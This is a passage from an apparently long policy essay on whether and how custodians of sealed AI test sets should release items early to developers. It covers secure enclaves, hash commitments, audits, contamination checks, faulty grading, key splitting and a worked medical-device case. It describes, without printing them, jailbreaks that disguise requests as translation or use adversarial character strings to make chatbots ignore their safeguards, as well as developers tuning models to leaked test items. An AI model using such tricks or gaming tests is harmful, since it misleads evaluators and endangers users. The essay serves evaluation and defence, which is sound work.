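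Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the pilot. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code or confine it to the agreed list, because rewriting the code to use only open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this when it went ahead with the pilot. Outsiders also cannot build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

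That last gap seems the most serious. An enclave's protection assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker will not conspire against its users, and here the cloud company, Google, was also the developer under test. Google would have had to subvert its own security product to read a few prompts, which seems unlikely. Still, the evaluators had to trust Google to some extent, and using another company's cloud would have reduced that need.

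Trask and colleagues also reported that the method took a lot of coordination, for legal agreements and code review, though it added less than 5 percent to the computing. The pilot used one chip, but larger models would need many linked together. The pilot was still a big advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, which tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset.

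### Sealed exams and hash commitments

Custodians can cheat as well as developers. If a custodian dislikes a result, it could quietly change the questions and run the test again. To guard against this, it can publish a hash of the test (a hash commitment) in advance. When it later releases the questions, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches.

*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, has 1,200 sealed items. One hash covers the numbers in the items, and others cover the software that contains the wording and the grader. A program generates the items from a secret key, so if they leak, the benchmark's creators can generate a new set from a new key. The creators run the test for developers on request and return overall results.

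Cruz and Aji propose an exam whose organisers would publish a hash of an encrypted archive of the tasks. Without the encryption, someone who guessed a short question could confirm the guess by hashing it. Developers would have to freeze their models before the exam, without knowing even what kinds of task to expect. Afterwards the organisers would release the tasks and the scoring code. Models that stay on the developer's own servers would get a lower assurance rating, because the organisers could not be sure that they had stayed frozen. Cruz and Aji have not yet tried the exam.

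*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system that runs continuously. Contributors commit to their tests by hash and run them on the registered models. Reviewers see a small random portion of each test, as images that are hard to copy, and the platform publishes the whole test once the test is retired. The prototype scores new models immediately, so a developer may already have trained its new model on questions that its previous model received. Testing every model at the same time and then discarding the questions would be fairer, but someone would have to keep writing good new ones.

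A matching hash shows that the questions have not changed, but does not show that they are good or that the developer lacked access to them. Epoch could have published a correct hash of FrontierMath in November 2024 without revealing anything about OpenAI's access.

Hashes could also help with code-breaks, though this is a proposal, not current practice. A custodian could hash every item separately, adding a random number to each so that nobody could confirm a guess about its contents. It could then give a developer one item with its random number, and the developer could verify that the item came from the sealed set without seeing any others.

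### Conflicts of interest and audits

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) object to custodians that also sell to the companies they test. Their main example is Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers and ranks their models on its private SEAL leaderboards. OpenAI and Cohere were customers. A custodian like this has a reason to write tests that suit its clients, and even an honest one may use the same people to write training answers and to judge models.

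Bansal and Maini simulated the honest case, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the staff of two rival companies. Each model answered the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 new queries. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 51 percent of the time, while Claude preferred it 39 percent of the time, a difference of about 12 points. Human staff may behave differently, and Bansal and Maini say they do not see this effect in Scale's actual rankings.

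They recommend that custodians publish their financial ties and separate the people who supply training data from those who run tests, as financial firms separate divisions with conflicting interests. Epoch AI already discloses some of its ties on its *Funders* page, which lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, including a FrontierMath data audit for OpenAI in 2026. It also promises to disclose data access agreements. Most of Epoch's money comes from donors, which should make it easier for Epoch to displease a developer.

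Outsiders cannot judge from disclosure whether the questions are good. Wohnig and colleagues complain that the custodian of a private benchmark alone controls access, updates and scoring. *TRUCE* (2024) partly addresses this by having an auditor check a sample of the items and approve the benchmark only if every sampled item passes. If a tenth of the items are faulty, a random sample of 20 has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a hundred is faulty, the chance is 18 percent. Sampling is therefore good at catching widespread carelessness but would probably miss a few questions planted to favour a client. The auditor also becomes another person who could leak the test.

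Wohnig and colleagues propose adding a board with rotating members from several institutions and publishing statistics on each test's topics and difficulty. They suggest NIST or MLCommons as possible hosts. Releasing all retired questions would allow the most thorough check, but it is poorly suited to safety prompts that would still be dangerous if made public.

### Whether custodians allow early access

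Outsiders can't easily tell whether the large custodians already have a clause that lets a developer see a sealed item early. The information they have released is mostly about secrecy and who may run the test. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, has a public test set for practice and a private one on which developers can request an evaluation. MLCommons put the suppliers of its AILuminate prompts under strict non-disclosure terms and did not share the prompts widely even within its own working groups. Scale AI keeps its SEAL questions private. It remains unclear what any of them would do if a developer had an urgent reason to see one item. The same is true of the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

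NIST's road map and public answers do not mention early access either, but participants must accept an evaluation plan and a participation agreement, and a term on early access would more likely appear there. A custodian's private contracts may also differ from its public description, as FrontierMath's did for about two months.

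## When early access is justified

A custodian writing an early-access clause could start from the clinical rules, but copying them word for word would disclose too much in some cases and too little in others. Treatment codes and test items differ in ways that affect who should be able to initiate early access, what counts as an emergency and how much to disclose. Any rule adapted to these differences is still only a proposal.

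### Treatment codes and test items

A code-break exposes one entry in one trial, but an exposed test item loses its value for testing every model its reader trains later. If a custodian gives a developer 5 of its 200 safety prompts, those 5 will be useless for testing the developer's next ten models.

Disclosing even one item can also weaken items that nobody disclosed. In a large clinical trial, learning that one patient took the placebo reveals almost nothing about another, but test-writers often produce items in families. Someone who finds a trick for getting past a model's safeguards may write twenty prompts around it, and a developer who reads one of them has learned the trick. After disclosing one member of a family, a custodian should count the rest as weakened.

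Treatment codes in clinical trials are also kept secret for only a limited time. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, investigators should, where relevant, tell participants which treatment they received once the sponsor releases that information after unblinding. Many sealed test sets have no set date for release or retirement, so it is hard to judge whether a request for early access can wait. A custodian should first set that date.

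A doctor who breaks a code seldom gains more than some peace of mind, as the investigator in the Spanish prostate trial did. A developer gains a higher score, which it can show to customers. Developers also "benefit greatly from having truly uncontaminated test sets", as Epoch AI's side argued in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion of the OpenAI deal. But all labs share that benefit and it arrives slowly, while a higher score helps one company immediately. EMPIRIKAL-2 lets the treating doctor break the blind without anyone's agreement, but the rule for test sets cannot give the requester the final say. It should count only harm to people, not harm to the developer's business.

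Medical emergencies are usually visible, so people at the bedside can agree that a patient is having convulsions even if they disagree about the cause. An AI emergency may instead be a page of text that the evaluator thinks would help an attacker and the developer thinks is no worse than a textbook. It may also be hard to reproduce, because models answer differently from one run to the next, and a prompt that produced the text once may not produce it in the next nine attempts.

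The evaluator may have had little time with the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

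The rule should define an emergency before one occurs. For example, it could require that the failure recur in at least 5 of 20 fresh runs and that a specialist who works for neither side judge the answers usable. The right numbers would depend on the hazard, and one success in 20 is enough if a user can simply retry.

In a clinical trial, an emergency code-break begins with a request from a doctor who can see that something is wrong. With a sealed AI test, the custodian or evaluator often discovers the danger by reading the model's answers, and the developer cannot ask for a prompt without knowing that it matters. A rule for AI tests therefore has to let the custodian initiate early access as well as respond to requests.

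### A three-part test

Trial protocols already contain most of what such a rule needs. LIPS, the pain trial, limits code-breaks to questions that affect immediate care and cannot wait, and EMPIRIKAL-2 tells investigators to look for an alternative first. Adapted to sealed items, these conditions become three questions:

1. Would the sealed content change an urgent protective action?
2. Would waiting cause serious harm?
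3. Would no smaller disclosure do?

The custodian should open an item only if the answer to all three is yes.

A protective action is anything that reduces the danger, such as repairing the model, filtering its answers, switching off a feature or warning users. If the developer would take the same action without reading the item, reading it doesn't help, just as a doctor doesn't need the treatment code to set a trial participant's broken leg. This can rule out early access even when the danger is real. For example, a developer that lets anyone download a model's weights cannot recall the copies already in circulation. The failing prompts might help the developer build a safer successor but would do little for people exposed to the current model.

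To define serious harm, a custodian could borrow much of the clinical definition of a serious adverse event, and would probably want to add large-scale damage to systems that people depend on, such as power grids. Lost sales would not count. The harm also has to come from delaying access. A developer can usually postpone the release of a dangerous model while the custodian works out what to share, but not if millions of people already use it.

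A custodian can try several smaller disclosures before it hands over a sealed prompt. It can name the subject on which the model fails, describe the technique that causes the failure, or write a new prompt that uses the same technique. If none of these is enough, it can disclose one prompt and keep the rest sealed.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) bases its recommendations on established security principles such as least privilege (giving people no more access than their task needs), data minimisation and time limits. The paper is about developers letting outside evaluators examine their models, but a developer that holds evaluators to these principles can hardly object when a custodian applies them to the developer's own request for early access to a test set.

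### A dangerous failure in a deployed model

Suppose a custodian runs 400 sealed safety prompts on a widely used chatbot, and the chatbot responds to twelve of them with working instructions for attacking a water plant's control system. All twelve prompts present the request as a translation exercise. A second specialist agrees that the instructions are usable.

If the developer knows only that the failure involves industrial control systems and translation, it can block that combination for a few days without reading any of the prompts. This will annoy some engineers with innocent questions, but it gives the developer more time.

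To find the cause, the developer's staff need a prompt that reproduces the failure. The custodian should first try writing a new prompt that uses the translation trick, and run it several times to check that it causes the same failure. Sharing this prompt reveals the trick but keeps the wording of the twelve originals secret. Writing it might take an hour, which is short compared with the time the developer will need to repair the model.

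Sometimes no look-alike will work, because certain attacks depend on an exact string of characters and even a small change can break them. If several look-alikes fail, the answer to all three questions is yes, and the custodian should give the developer one of the twelve prompts.

The other eleven prompts are more useful if they stay sealed, because the custodian can run them again after the developer changes the model. If the model still answers nine of them, the developer has trained it to refuse one prompt without removing the fault. If the developer had received all twelve, it could have blocked every one of them, and nobody would know whether a thirteenth prompt still worked.

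Unless the test runs in an enclave, each recheck sends the eleven prompts through the developer's computers. A developer that gets a new result after every small change could also tune its model to the prompts without reading them. The custodian should therefore agree on a small number of rechecks in advance and report only how many prompts failed.

Public examples of a custodian doing this with a sealed set seem scarce. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI and Anthropic documents in saying that outside evaluations can help companies improve their safeguards, but they do not describe what the evaluators handed over. Outside testers who invent attacks as they go presumably pass on the prompts that worked, because a company can do little about a failure it cannot reproduce. But these testers may not plan to use the same prompts to measure later models, so they lose less by sharing them than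 a custodian would.

### Suspected contamination

A custodian may suspect that sealed items have ended up in a developer's training data. Checking directly requires comparing the items with the data, but the custodian and the developer each have good reason not to show the other what they hold.

A secure enclave might make it possible to check for a leak without anyone reading the test items or the training data. The developer would load its training data, and the custodian would load the items. A program approved by both would then search for long runs of identical words and report only how many items it found. This use is a proposal. Google's pilot used an enclave to run a test, and training data for a leading model would be vastly larger than a few sets of prompts. The search would also miss paraphrases and any design choices made by someone who had read the items, and a dishonest developer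 could leave out the incriminating files. A match would therefore be strong evidence of a leak, but finding no match would be much weaker evidence that there was none.

A model's answers can also reveal a leak. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits a public set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI became suspicious when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from a later version of the software.

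A custodian could set a similar trap by deliberately putting wrong answers in the key for a few items. A model that gives one of these exact answers has probably seen the key. This works only if an ordinary mistake wouldn't lead to the same answer, and the custodian would have to leave these items out of the score.

Questioning a model directly to check for contamination is riskier for a sealed set. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. GPT-5 had the task description, the correct solution and the tests, and 15 turns to vary its approach. Every model reproduced a solution, or exact details of a task description, for at least some tasks. In the cases of strong contamination, another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away. This did no harm because the tasks were already public, but a custodian that tried it with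 sealed items would be sending hints about them to three companies.

Suspected contamination justifies an investigation, but not opening the sealed test set early. If the enclave finds a test item in a developer's data, the custodian could reasonably show the developer that evidence, because the developer already has the text, though it may not have known that the text was a test item.

### Faulty items and grading

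A developer that gets a bad score may claim that the test is wrong, and may well be right. In the original release of FrontierMath, Epoch AI estimated that 7 percent of the problems had errors. It wrote in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it was collecting errors and would correct them periodically. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it released a version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350 and six times the first estimate.

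Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Models ranked in much the same order after the correction, but all their scores rose. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that takes some of its figures from a secondary leaderboard, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 35 percent on the Tier 4 problems before the correction and 72.5 percent after it. That is a rise from about 17 of 48 private problems to 29 or 30 of 41. The gain is roughly a dozen problems, and Epoch had corrected exactly a dozen in Tier 4. The match may be partly luck, but the test seems to have been marking right answers wrong.

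A developer could have justifiably complained about its FrontierMath score in 2025, but it would not have needed to see the sealed problems if the custodian could repair them.

Epoch did the repair itself, but OpenAI already had most of the test problems and may have paid for the work, since Epoch did a FrontierMath data audit for OpenAI in 2026. This case therefore doesn't clearly show a custodian managing alone. However, a custodian can accept money for an audit without showing the payer the material being audited.

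AI-assisted review can also open a test by accident. If a custodian sends the items and answers to a commercial model over the internet, the company behind that model receives everything it could have requested in an opening. In its May notice, Epoch did not name the AI models it used. A custodian would do better to run the reviewing model on its own computers.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows what this kind of repair involves. Each task describes a real software problem, and hidden tests check whether the model's code changes solve it. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent). OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks this way, so the tasks known to be faulty make up about 16 percent of the full set.

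The most common fault was overly strict tests. In one task, the model had to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data it uses). The hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a good solution with a different name would fail. In other tasks, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One task's description mentioned a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

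Finding these faults does not require a model developer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI had recommended. An automated filter first used the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests to flag 286 of the 731 tasks. Human-supervised AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate group of engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

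A custodian already has the instructions and the tests, and it also has the attempts if its agreement lets it keep the models' answers. Paying for the review is likely to be harder. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, for a total of more than 1,400 reviews. A small nonprofit might need outside funding for that, but it would not need the developer's staff.

Letting developers choose which items to check can also bias scores. OpenAI looked for faults in the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model had trouble with, which made sense because it wanted to know why progress had slowed. But some faults help the model. In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers thought the main fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Developers have little reason to dispute such items, and if a custodian repairs only the items they do dispute, scores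 will drift upwards even if every repair is correct.

The custodian should review all the items, or a random sample if it cannot review them all. It could begin with items where models from rival companies agree on an answer that the key marks wrong. This would find bad keys quickly, but only the ones that lower scores.

A grading fault in a safety test can be urgent because, if the grader marks dangerous answers as harmless, people may be relying on a false score. The custodian can deal with the immediate danger by withdrawing the score, without showing anyone the items. Once it has permanently retired a broken item, it can publish that item so that others can check the diagnosis, unless the item is hazardous or closely resembles others still in use.

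### Courts and regulators

If a court or regulator uses its legal power to demand sealed items, the custodian has to comply, even if its own rule forbids early access. This kind of access is expected in clinical trials. Under the European Medicines Agency's text, investigators should give regulators direct access to any trial records they request.

If a regulator reads test items in confidence, they can remain sealed for the purposes of the test, because the developer still has not seen them. A lawsuit in which the developer is a party is harder to handle, because each side can normally examine the evidence against it. The custodian can ask the court to restrict the items to the lawyers and an independent expert. The custodian might also offer to run the test for that expert and submit only the results, if those would be enough to resolve the court's question.

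A regulator may also ask for early access without using any legal power. The custodian should then apply the three questions as usual. An official who wants to know whether a test is good may be satisfied with a description of its topics and a few retired items.

### Items that are themselves hazardous

When a sealed item contains information that would be dangerous if misused, the custodian has to weigh the harm from waiting against the harm that disclosure could do. Charnock and colleagues discuss a similar problem with safety test records, which may contain details about particular pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards. They suggest removing sensitive details that are not central to the result, restricting the most dangerous reports to evaluators with strong security, and using confidentiality agreements. Their suggestions concern what developers show to evaluators, but a custodian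 could take the same precautions. For example, if a biology prompt makes a model fail because of the prompt's unusual format, the custodian can disclose the format with harmless content in place of the biology.

Sometimes someone other than the AI developer most needs to know what a sealed test contains. Suppose a sealed hacking test relies on a flaw in a popular web browser, and the custodian learns that the browser's maker has never fixed it. The maker can protect its users only if someone reports the flaw. Telling the maker would not normally count as opening the test set, but some companies, such as Google, make both browsers and AI models. In that case, the custodian should report the flaw to the browser's security team without mentioning that it came from an AI test. The item may still become useless once the flaw is public, but protecting the browser's users matters more than keeping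 one test item.

### Requests to refuse

A low score does not endanger anyone. It may be a good reason to audit the test, as FrontierMath showed, but the custodian can do that without the developer. A developer certain that its score is wrong can offer to pay for an independent review.

A launch deadline alone does not justify early access, because the company chose the date. If the custodian needs two weeks to write look-alike prompts, the developer can launch two weeks late or launch without the score. If the launch would fix a danger to current users, that danger, rather than the deadline, might justify early access, and the custodian should judge it by the same three questions.

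Debugging is a more understandable reason for early access. A model can fail because of how it connects to the test rather than because it lacks ability. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath, for example, a model must submit its answer as a short Python function that has no comments and finishes running within 30 seconds. A model could solve the problem and still be marked wrong. But such faults should also appear on public items, and Epoch has published twelve problems along with models' attempts at them. If a fault appears only on sealed items, the custodian can pass on the error message after checking that it does not contain part of the problem.

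Requests for early access for marketing are the easiest to refuse. A company that wants to show customers an impressive problem its model has solved can use a public problem or wait until the custodian retires a sealed one.

The table gives the proposed verdict for each ground.

| Ground | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failure in a deployed model | Open one item if look-alikes do not work | Engineers need to reproduce the failure, and users are at risk until they fix it |
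| Dangerous failure in an unreleased model | Normally refuse | The developer can postpone the release |
| Suspected contamination | Refuse | The custodian can examine answers or search the training data in an enclave |
| Faulty item or grading | Refuse | The custodian can withdraw the score and repair the test |
| Binding demand from a court or regulator | Comply, with limits on who sees the items | The law overrides the custodian's rule, but the developer may not need to see them |
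| Hazardous item | Tell whoever can remove the hazard | That is often someone other than the AI developer |
| Low score | Refuse, but consider an audit | The test may be wrong, but nobody is in danger |
| Launch deadline | Refuse | Waiting costs the developer time and money |
| Debugging | Refuse | Public items and error messages should be enough |
| Marketing | Refuse | The content protects nobody |

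### Never open, or open whenever it might help

Of the ten grounds in the table, only a dangerous failure in a deployed model normally justifies giving a sealed item to the developer. There is a reasonable case for allowing no exceptions and having the custodian write new items when it needs to demonstrate a danger. Any exception will attract requests, and a developer under pressure can make almost anything sound urgent. The custodian may also depend on that developer for money or for access to its next model, which makes refusing harder. Exposure can also badly damage a test. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because they increasingly reflected how much of the test had appeared in a model's training data.

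Under a complete ban, an evaluator can show the developer a failure only by writing a new prompt, which may not reproduce it. An evaluator who believes that lives are at risk will probably break the ban and send the developer the sealed prompts, perhaps all of them, and may not keep a record. An agreed exception would let that evaluator send one prompt and keep the others sealed.

On a permissive view, the developer should get whatever it thinks it needs to repair a dangerous model. It is usually the only party that can make the repair, and a benchmark score matters very little compared with an attack on a water supply. The custodian may also misunderstand the failure because it cannot see inside the model. If it blames the translation trick when the real cause is the length of the prompts, its look-alikes could lead the engineers to fix the wrong problem.

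This is why the custodian should disclose a real item if its look-alikes do not work or do not help, but should not hand over the whole family. The custodian has to keep a few prompts back to test whether the repair worked, which protects the public as well as the score.

For capability tests, the three questions lead to almost the same result as a complete ban, because it is hard to think of a mathematics problem whose early disclosure would protect anyone. For safety tests, the case for early access depends largely on how often a look-alike can reproduce a dangerous failure, and there seem to be no published figures on this. Custodians could collect some with fairly little work by writing three look-alikes for every prompt that gets a dangerous answer and recording how many reproduce the failure. If nearly all of them do, a complete ban would do very little harm. If half of them don't,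 custodians will need the exception regularly, along with a larger reserve set to replace the items they disclose.

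## Requesting, approving and limiting access

A custodian that adopts the three questions must also decide who answers them, how quickly, and what the developer receives if every answer is yes. This section proposes a procedure and borrows parts of it from clinical-trial software, hospital records and cryptography.

In a hypothetical case, a custodian holds a sealed safety test of 300 prompts, all designed to elicit instructions for tampering with medical devices such as insulin pumps. One Friday afternoon, the custodian finishes running them on a chatbot with millions of users. The chatbot fails 120 items by giving instructions that a specialist judges usable. Eighty of the failing prompts are in ordinary language, and the other 40 each contain a different string of seemingly meaningless characters that makes the chatbot ignore its safeguards. That evening, the chatbot's developer asks to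 open 30 of the failed items.

### From request to closure

The procedure has five steps:

1. A person entitled to ask sends a request that names the model version, the danger, the planned protective action and the information needed for it.
2. The custodian checks who is asking.
3. Two of three appointed deciders answer the three questions.
4. The custodian makes the smallest disclosure that is enough for the protective action.
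5. The custodian ends the access and marks the items as exposed.

The developer should register in advance two or three members of its safety team who may request access, and the custodian should ignore requests from anyone else at the developer. The evaluator and the custodian's staff can also make requests. Hurel and colleagues list a contract term that goes further, requiring evaluators to tell the developer about certain dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours of finding them.

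A developer cannot name items it has never seen. It can ask only for a number and a kind, and the custodian picks.

Engineers should state what they need to know on the request form before anyone tells them what is available. If they need only the topic and the technique, the custodian may not have to open any items. The form also has to identify the model version; otherwise, the developer could repair one version while its users are using another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest arbitrary ID numbers, which identify a version without revealing how the developer built it.

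The identity check matters because an impostor could obtain 30 working attacks. The custodian should call the requester back on a number it already has and ask for a second proof of identity, such as a hardware security key. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes limiting some test content to researchers who register and accept terms of use. People who may need early access should register and sign the terms when the custodian first agrees to test a model, so that nobody has to negotiate them during an urgent request.

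### Who decides, and who stays out

The three people who decide could be the custodian's duty officer, an outside specialist in the hazard, and someone from an institution with no stake in the result, such as a university or a standards body. Cruz and Aji divide their proposed exam among separate groups so that no group controls all of it. They would also bar task writers from entering models, much as the international school Olympiads bar problem contributors from training students.

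People who work for the developer, hold shares in it or have recently taken its money should not vote. Neither should people with ties to its competitors, who might gain from a refusal and would gain from reading the items. The people who wrote the prompts can explain how the prompts work but should not vote either.

The custodian gets only one of the three votes because its own interests could sway its decision. It might refuse access to avoid paying to replace exposed items, or approve it because it depends on the developer for funding. Limiting the custodian to one vote would not help if the developer owned the test, as OpenAI owned FrontierMath.

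In a narrow field, these exclusions may leave almost nobody eligible. If every specialist in insulin pump security has consulted for the developer, the custodian should ask one of them for advice, disclose the tie, and find a less specialised person to vote.

A refusal should be in writing and state which of the three questions the request failed. The developer can then narrow its request or appeal once to a fourth person, who took no part in the decision and must rule within the same time limit. In the meantime, the developer keeps any lesser disclosure it already has. Only refusals can be appealed, because disclosure cannot be undone once engineers have read an item.

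### Six levels of disclosure

The custodian should start at the top of this table and move down only when a level proves too little.

| Level | What the developer gets | In the medical-device case | Who can release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure category | The chatbot explains how to tamper with insulin pumps | Duty officer |
| 2 | Summary | It failed 120 of 300 prompts, 40 of them with character strings | Duty officer |
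| 3 | Newly written similar item | A new prompt that uses the same disguise | Duty officer, after a colleague compares it with the originals |
| 4 | One item, read under supervision | One of the 120 failing prompts | Two of three deciders |
| 5 | Item with its answer or grading rule | The prompt and what counts as a usable instruction | Two of three deciders, with a written reason why level 4 is not enough |
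| 6 | Whole set | All 300 prompts | Nobody, until the custodian retires the set |

Some custodians never grant access beyond the second level. *GUIGuard-Bench* returns only overall results from its private set and withholds even the tested model's answers to individual items.

Cruz and Aji suggest that organisers partly black out the working part of an attack when they publish security-sensitive tasks. This would also be a useful step between levels 3 and 4 when engineers need to see the structure of a prompt, but it doesn't work when they need the exact characters.

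Level 5 access can do more damage than it appears to. The right response to most safety prompts is a refusal, so the "answer" is the rule for judging responses, and revealing it for one item may reveal it for all 300. Engineers repairing a model rarely need the rule, because they can recognise without it a harmful response such as working instructions for disabling an insulin pump.

For the whole set, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes releasing items after a fixed embargo, such as one round of evaluation. Delayed release suits capability tests better than it suits a collection of working attacks.

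### Asking first or acting first

Hospitals have a similar conflict between secrecy and speed, and many let staff open protected electronic health records (EHRs) without prior approval. The American Medical Association describes the method in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* Someone outside a patient's care team must authenticate again and enter a specific reason to open a specially protected chart. Security or compliance staff monitor each access.

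Similarly, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* of the US federal regulations requires organisations that hold electronic health data to have an emergency access procedure and to give every user a unique name or number. In the *Electronic Health Record System Functional Model*, a draft standard from the health-data standards body HL7, emergency access ("breaking the glass") also triggers an audit record.

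Break-glass access, which is reviewed only after it is used, relies on deterrence. In a hospital, a nurse who snoops can lose her job, and the patient's chart remains usable. The custodian of a sealed test set cannot discipline a developer's engineers, and a test item they have read stays compromised whatever the review finds.

The duty officer should therefore be able to disclose first and explain the decision afterwards when the disclosure uses up little or none of the test set. If a deployed model fails dangerously, the officer should be able to send the failure category and a summary at once. If an item is hazardous, such as one that contains an unrepaired browser flaw, the officer should be able to warn the company that can repair it just as quickly. Reading a sealed item needs approval in advance, and so does answering a court's demand, which normally leaves time to consult a lawyer.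 The custodian refuses requests made on the remaining grounds, from suspected contamination to marketing.

### Controls on the readers

A person can approve a disclosure without reading the disclosed item. Software can send the item directly to the named readers and tell other staff only that an opening took place. Sealed Envelope's *Unblinding (code-break)* describes mediated code-breaks that work this way.

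The named readers should see the item in a reading room, physical or virtual, from which nothing can be removed. Hurel and colleagues recommend "no-export environments" and session logs for evaluators who examine a developer's model, and a custodian can use both when a developer's staff examine a test item. The engineers also have to run the prompt and watch what the model does, so the room needs a copy of the model or a private connection to one. Most developers would probably accept this only on their own premises, with someone from the custodian watching.

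A reading room limits how many people know the item, but the item is still no longer usable for testing that developer's models, because the engineers fit their repair to what they read and eventually have to apply that repair to the models.

Access should expire automatically, perhaps after 72 hours, and an extension should need a new decision. Hurel and colleagues also recommend termination checklists and searches for dormant accounts, which can uncover old logins that still work.

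The developer should keep its readers apart from the staff who train the model or choose between versions of it. Drug companies already do this with trial staff. ACRO and TransCelerate's *Safeguarding Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), a guide from two industry groups, recommends separate blinded and unblinded roles, with controlled accounts and distribution lists. It names reports from randomisation systems as a common source of accidental unblinding, because the wrong person has access or is on the mailing list. An incident channel that copies every message to forty engineers would create the same risk for a developer.

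Separation is hardest when the repair involves training. The readers can then build a filter outside the model or write new examples for their colleagues to train on. Those examples will reflect some of what the readers learned, so the separation is only partial. A small developer may not have enough engineers even for partial separation.

### Splitting the key among custodians

A rule that requires two approvals is weak if one employee can decrypt the test alone. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way to divide a secret number, such as a decryption key, among several people so that any group of a chosen size, such as two out of three, can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

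Suppose the key is 11. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The custodian's computer picks a random slope, here 5, and calculates 11 + 5*x* for each holder:

- At *x* = 1, the share is 16.
- At *x* = 2, the sum is 21, so the share is 4.
- At *x* = 3, the sum is 26, so the share is 9.

The first two holders can recover the key by working out the slope. From *x* = 1 to *x* = 2 the line changes by 4 − 16 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Going back from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives 16 − 5 = 11, the key.

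The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 16 at *x* = 1. Each possible key from 0 to 16 fits exactly one such line, so a key of 3, for instance, requires a slope of 13. Since the computer chose the slope at random, all 17 keys remain equally likely. A real key is a far larger number, but the arithmetic is the same.

Each item needs its own key; otherwise, two holders who met to open one prompt would unlock all 300. The machine that combines the shares should destroy the key after use, as Shamir proposed for a device that signs company cheques.

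Requiring all three holders would be stricter, but a single lost key would then block access. The International Association for Cryptologic Research required all three trustees' keys for its 2025 election, and one trustee lost his. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that nobody could decrypt the result and that the association decided to rerun the vote with a two-of-three scheme. heise's *Key gone* observes that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. A two-of-three scheme allows any two trustees to collude, but for a safety test that risk is probably worth accepting, since a lockout would leave the custodian unable to help in an emergency.

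When a holder leaves, the custodian can keep the same key, 11, and issue new shares by drawing another line through it. With a slope of 3, the shares become 14, 0 and 3. Someone who combined the first holder's old share, 16, with the second holder's new one, 0, would get 15 instead of 11. Two old shares would still give the key, so the remaining holders have to destroy their old ones.

Key splitting protects stored items and the reserve set, but it offers little protection against an evaluator who has just run the test and has all 300 prompts open on a laptop.

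### The request for 30 items

In the medical-device case, the duty officer sends the developer the failure category and the summary at 5 p.m. on Friday, without asking anyone. An hour later, the developer blocks all questions about medical-device software. The custodian then runs the first of the three rechecks it agreed to. The block stops all 80 prompts in ordinary language but none of the 40 with character strings.

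The custodian's staff then try to write look-alikes for the 40. A string stops working when they change a few of its characters, and also when they move it intact to a new question.

At 9 p.m. the developer's registered safety lead asks for 30 of the 40 prompts. Her team's filter for such strings was built from publicly known examples, and it missed every one of these. She wants the engineers to rebuild it using the 30, so that the custodian can test it on the other ten. The officer calls her back on the registered number and reaches the outside specialist by 10 p.m.

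The two deciders agree that seeing the prompts would change what the engineers do. They are less sure that waiting would cause serious harm, because the developer could switch the chatbot off until Monday. The safety lead replies that hospitals use it too, and that a sudden shutdown could hurt patients. The deciders accept this, though a stricter pair might have told her to keep the chatbot running only for hospitals.

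Nobody has shown that the engineers need 30 examples, so the deciders approve five and let three named readers see only the prompts. By noon on Saturday the readers have a new filter, but in the second recheck nine of the ten held-back prompts still get through. The deciders then approve the other 25 examples.

By Saturday evening the readers have seen 30 items. The other 270 are still sealed, including 90 that the chatbot failed and 180 that it passed. The custodian saves its last recheck for the finished filter. On Monday evening the readers' accounts expire, and the custodian marks the 30 items as exposed.

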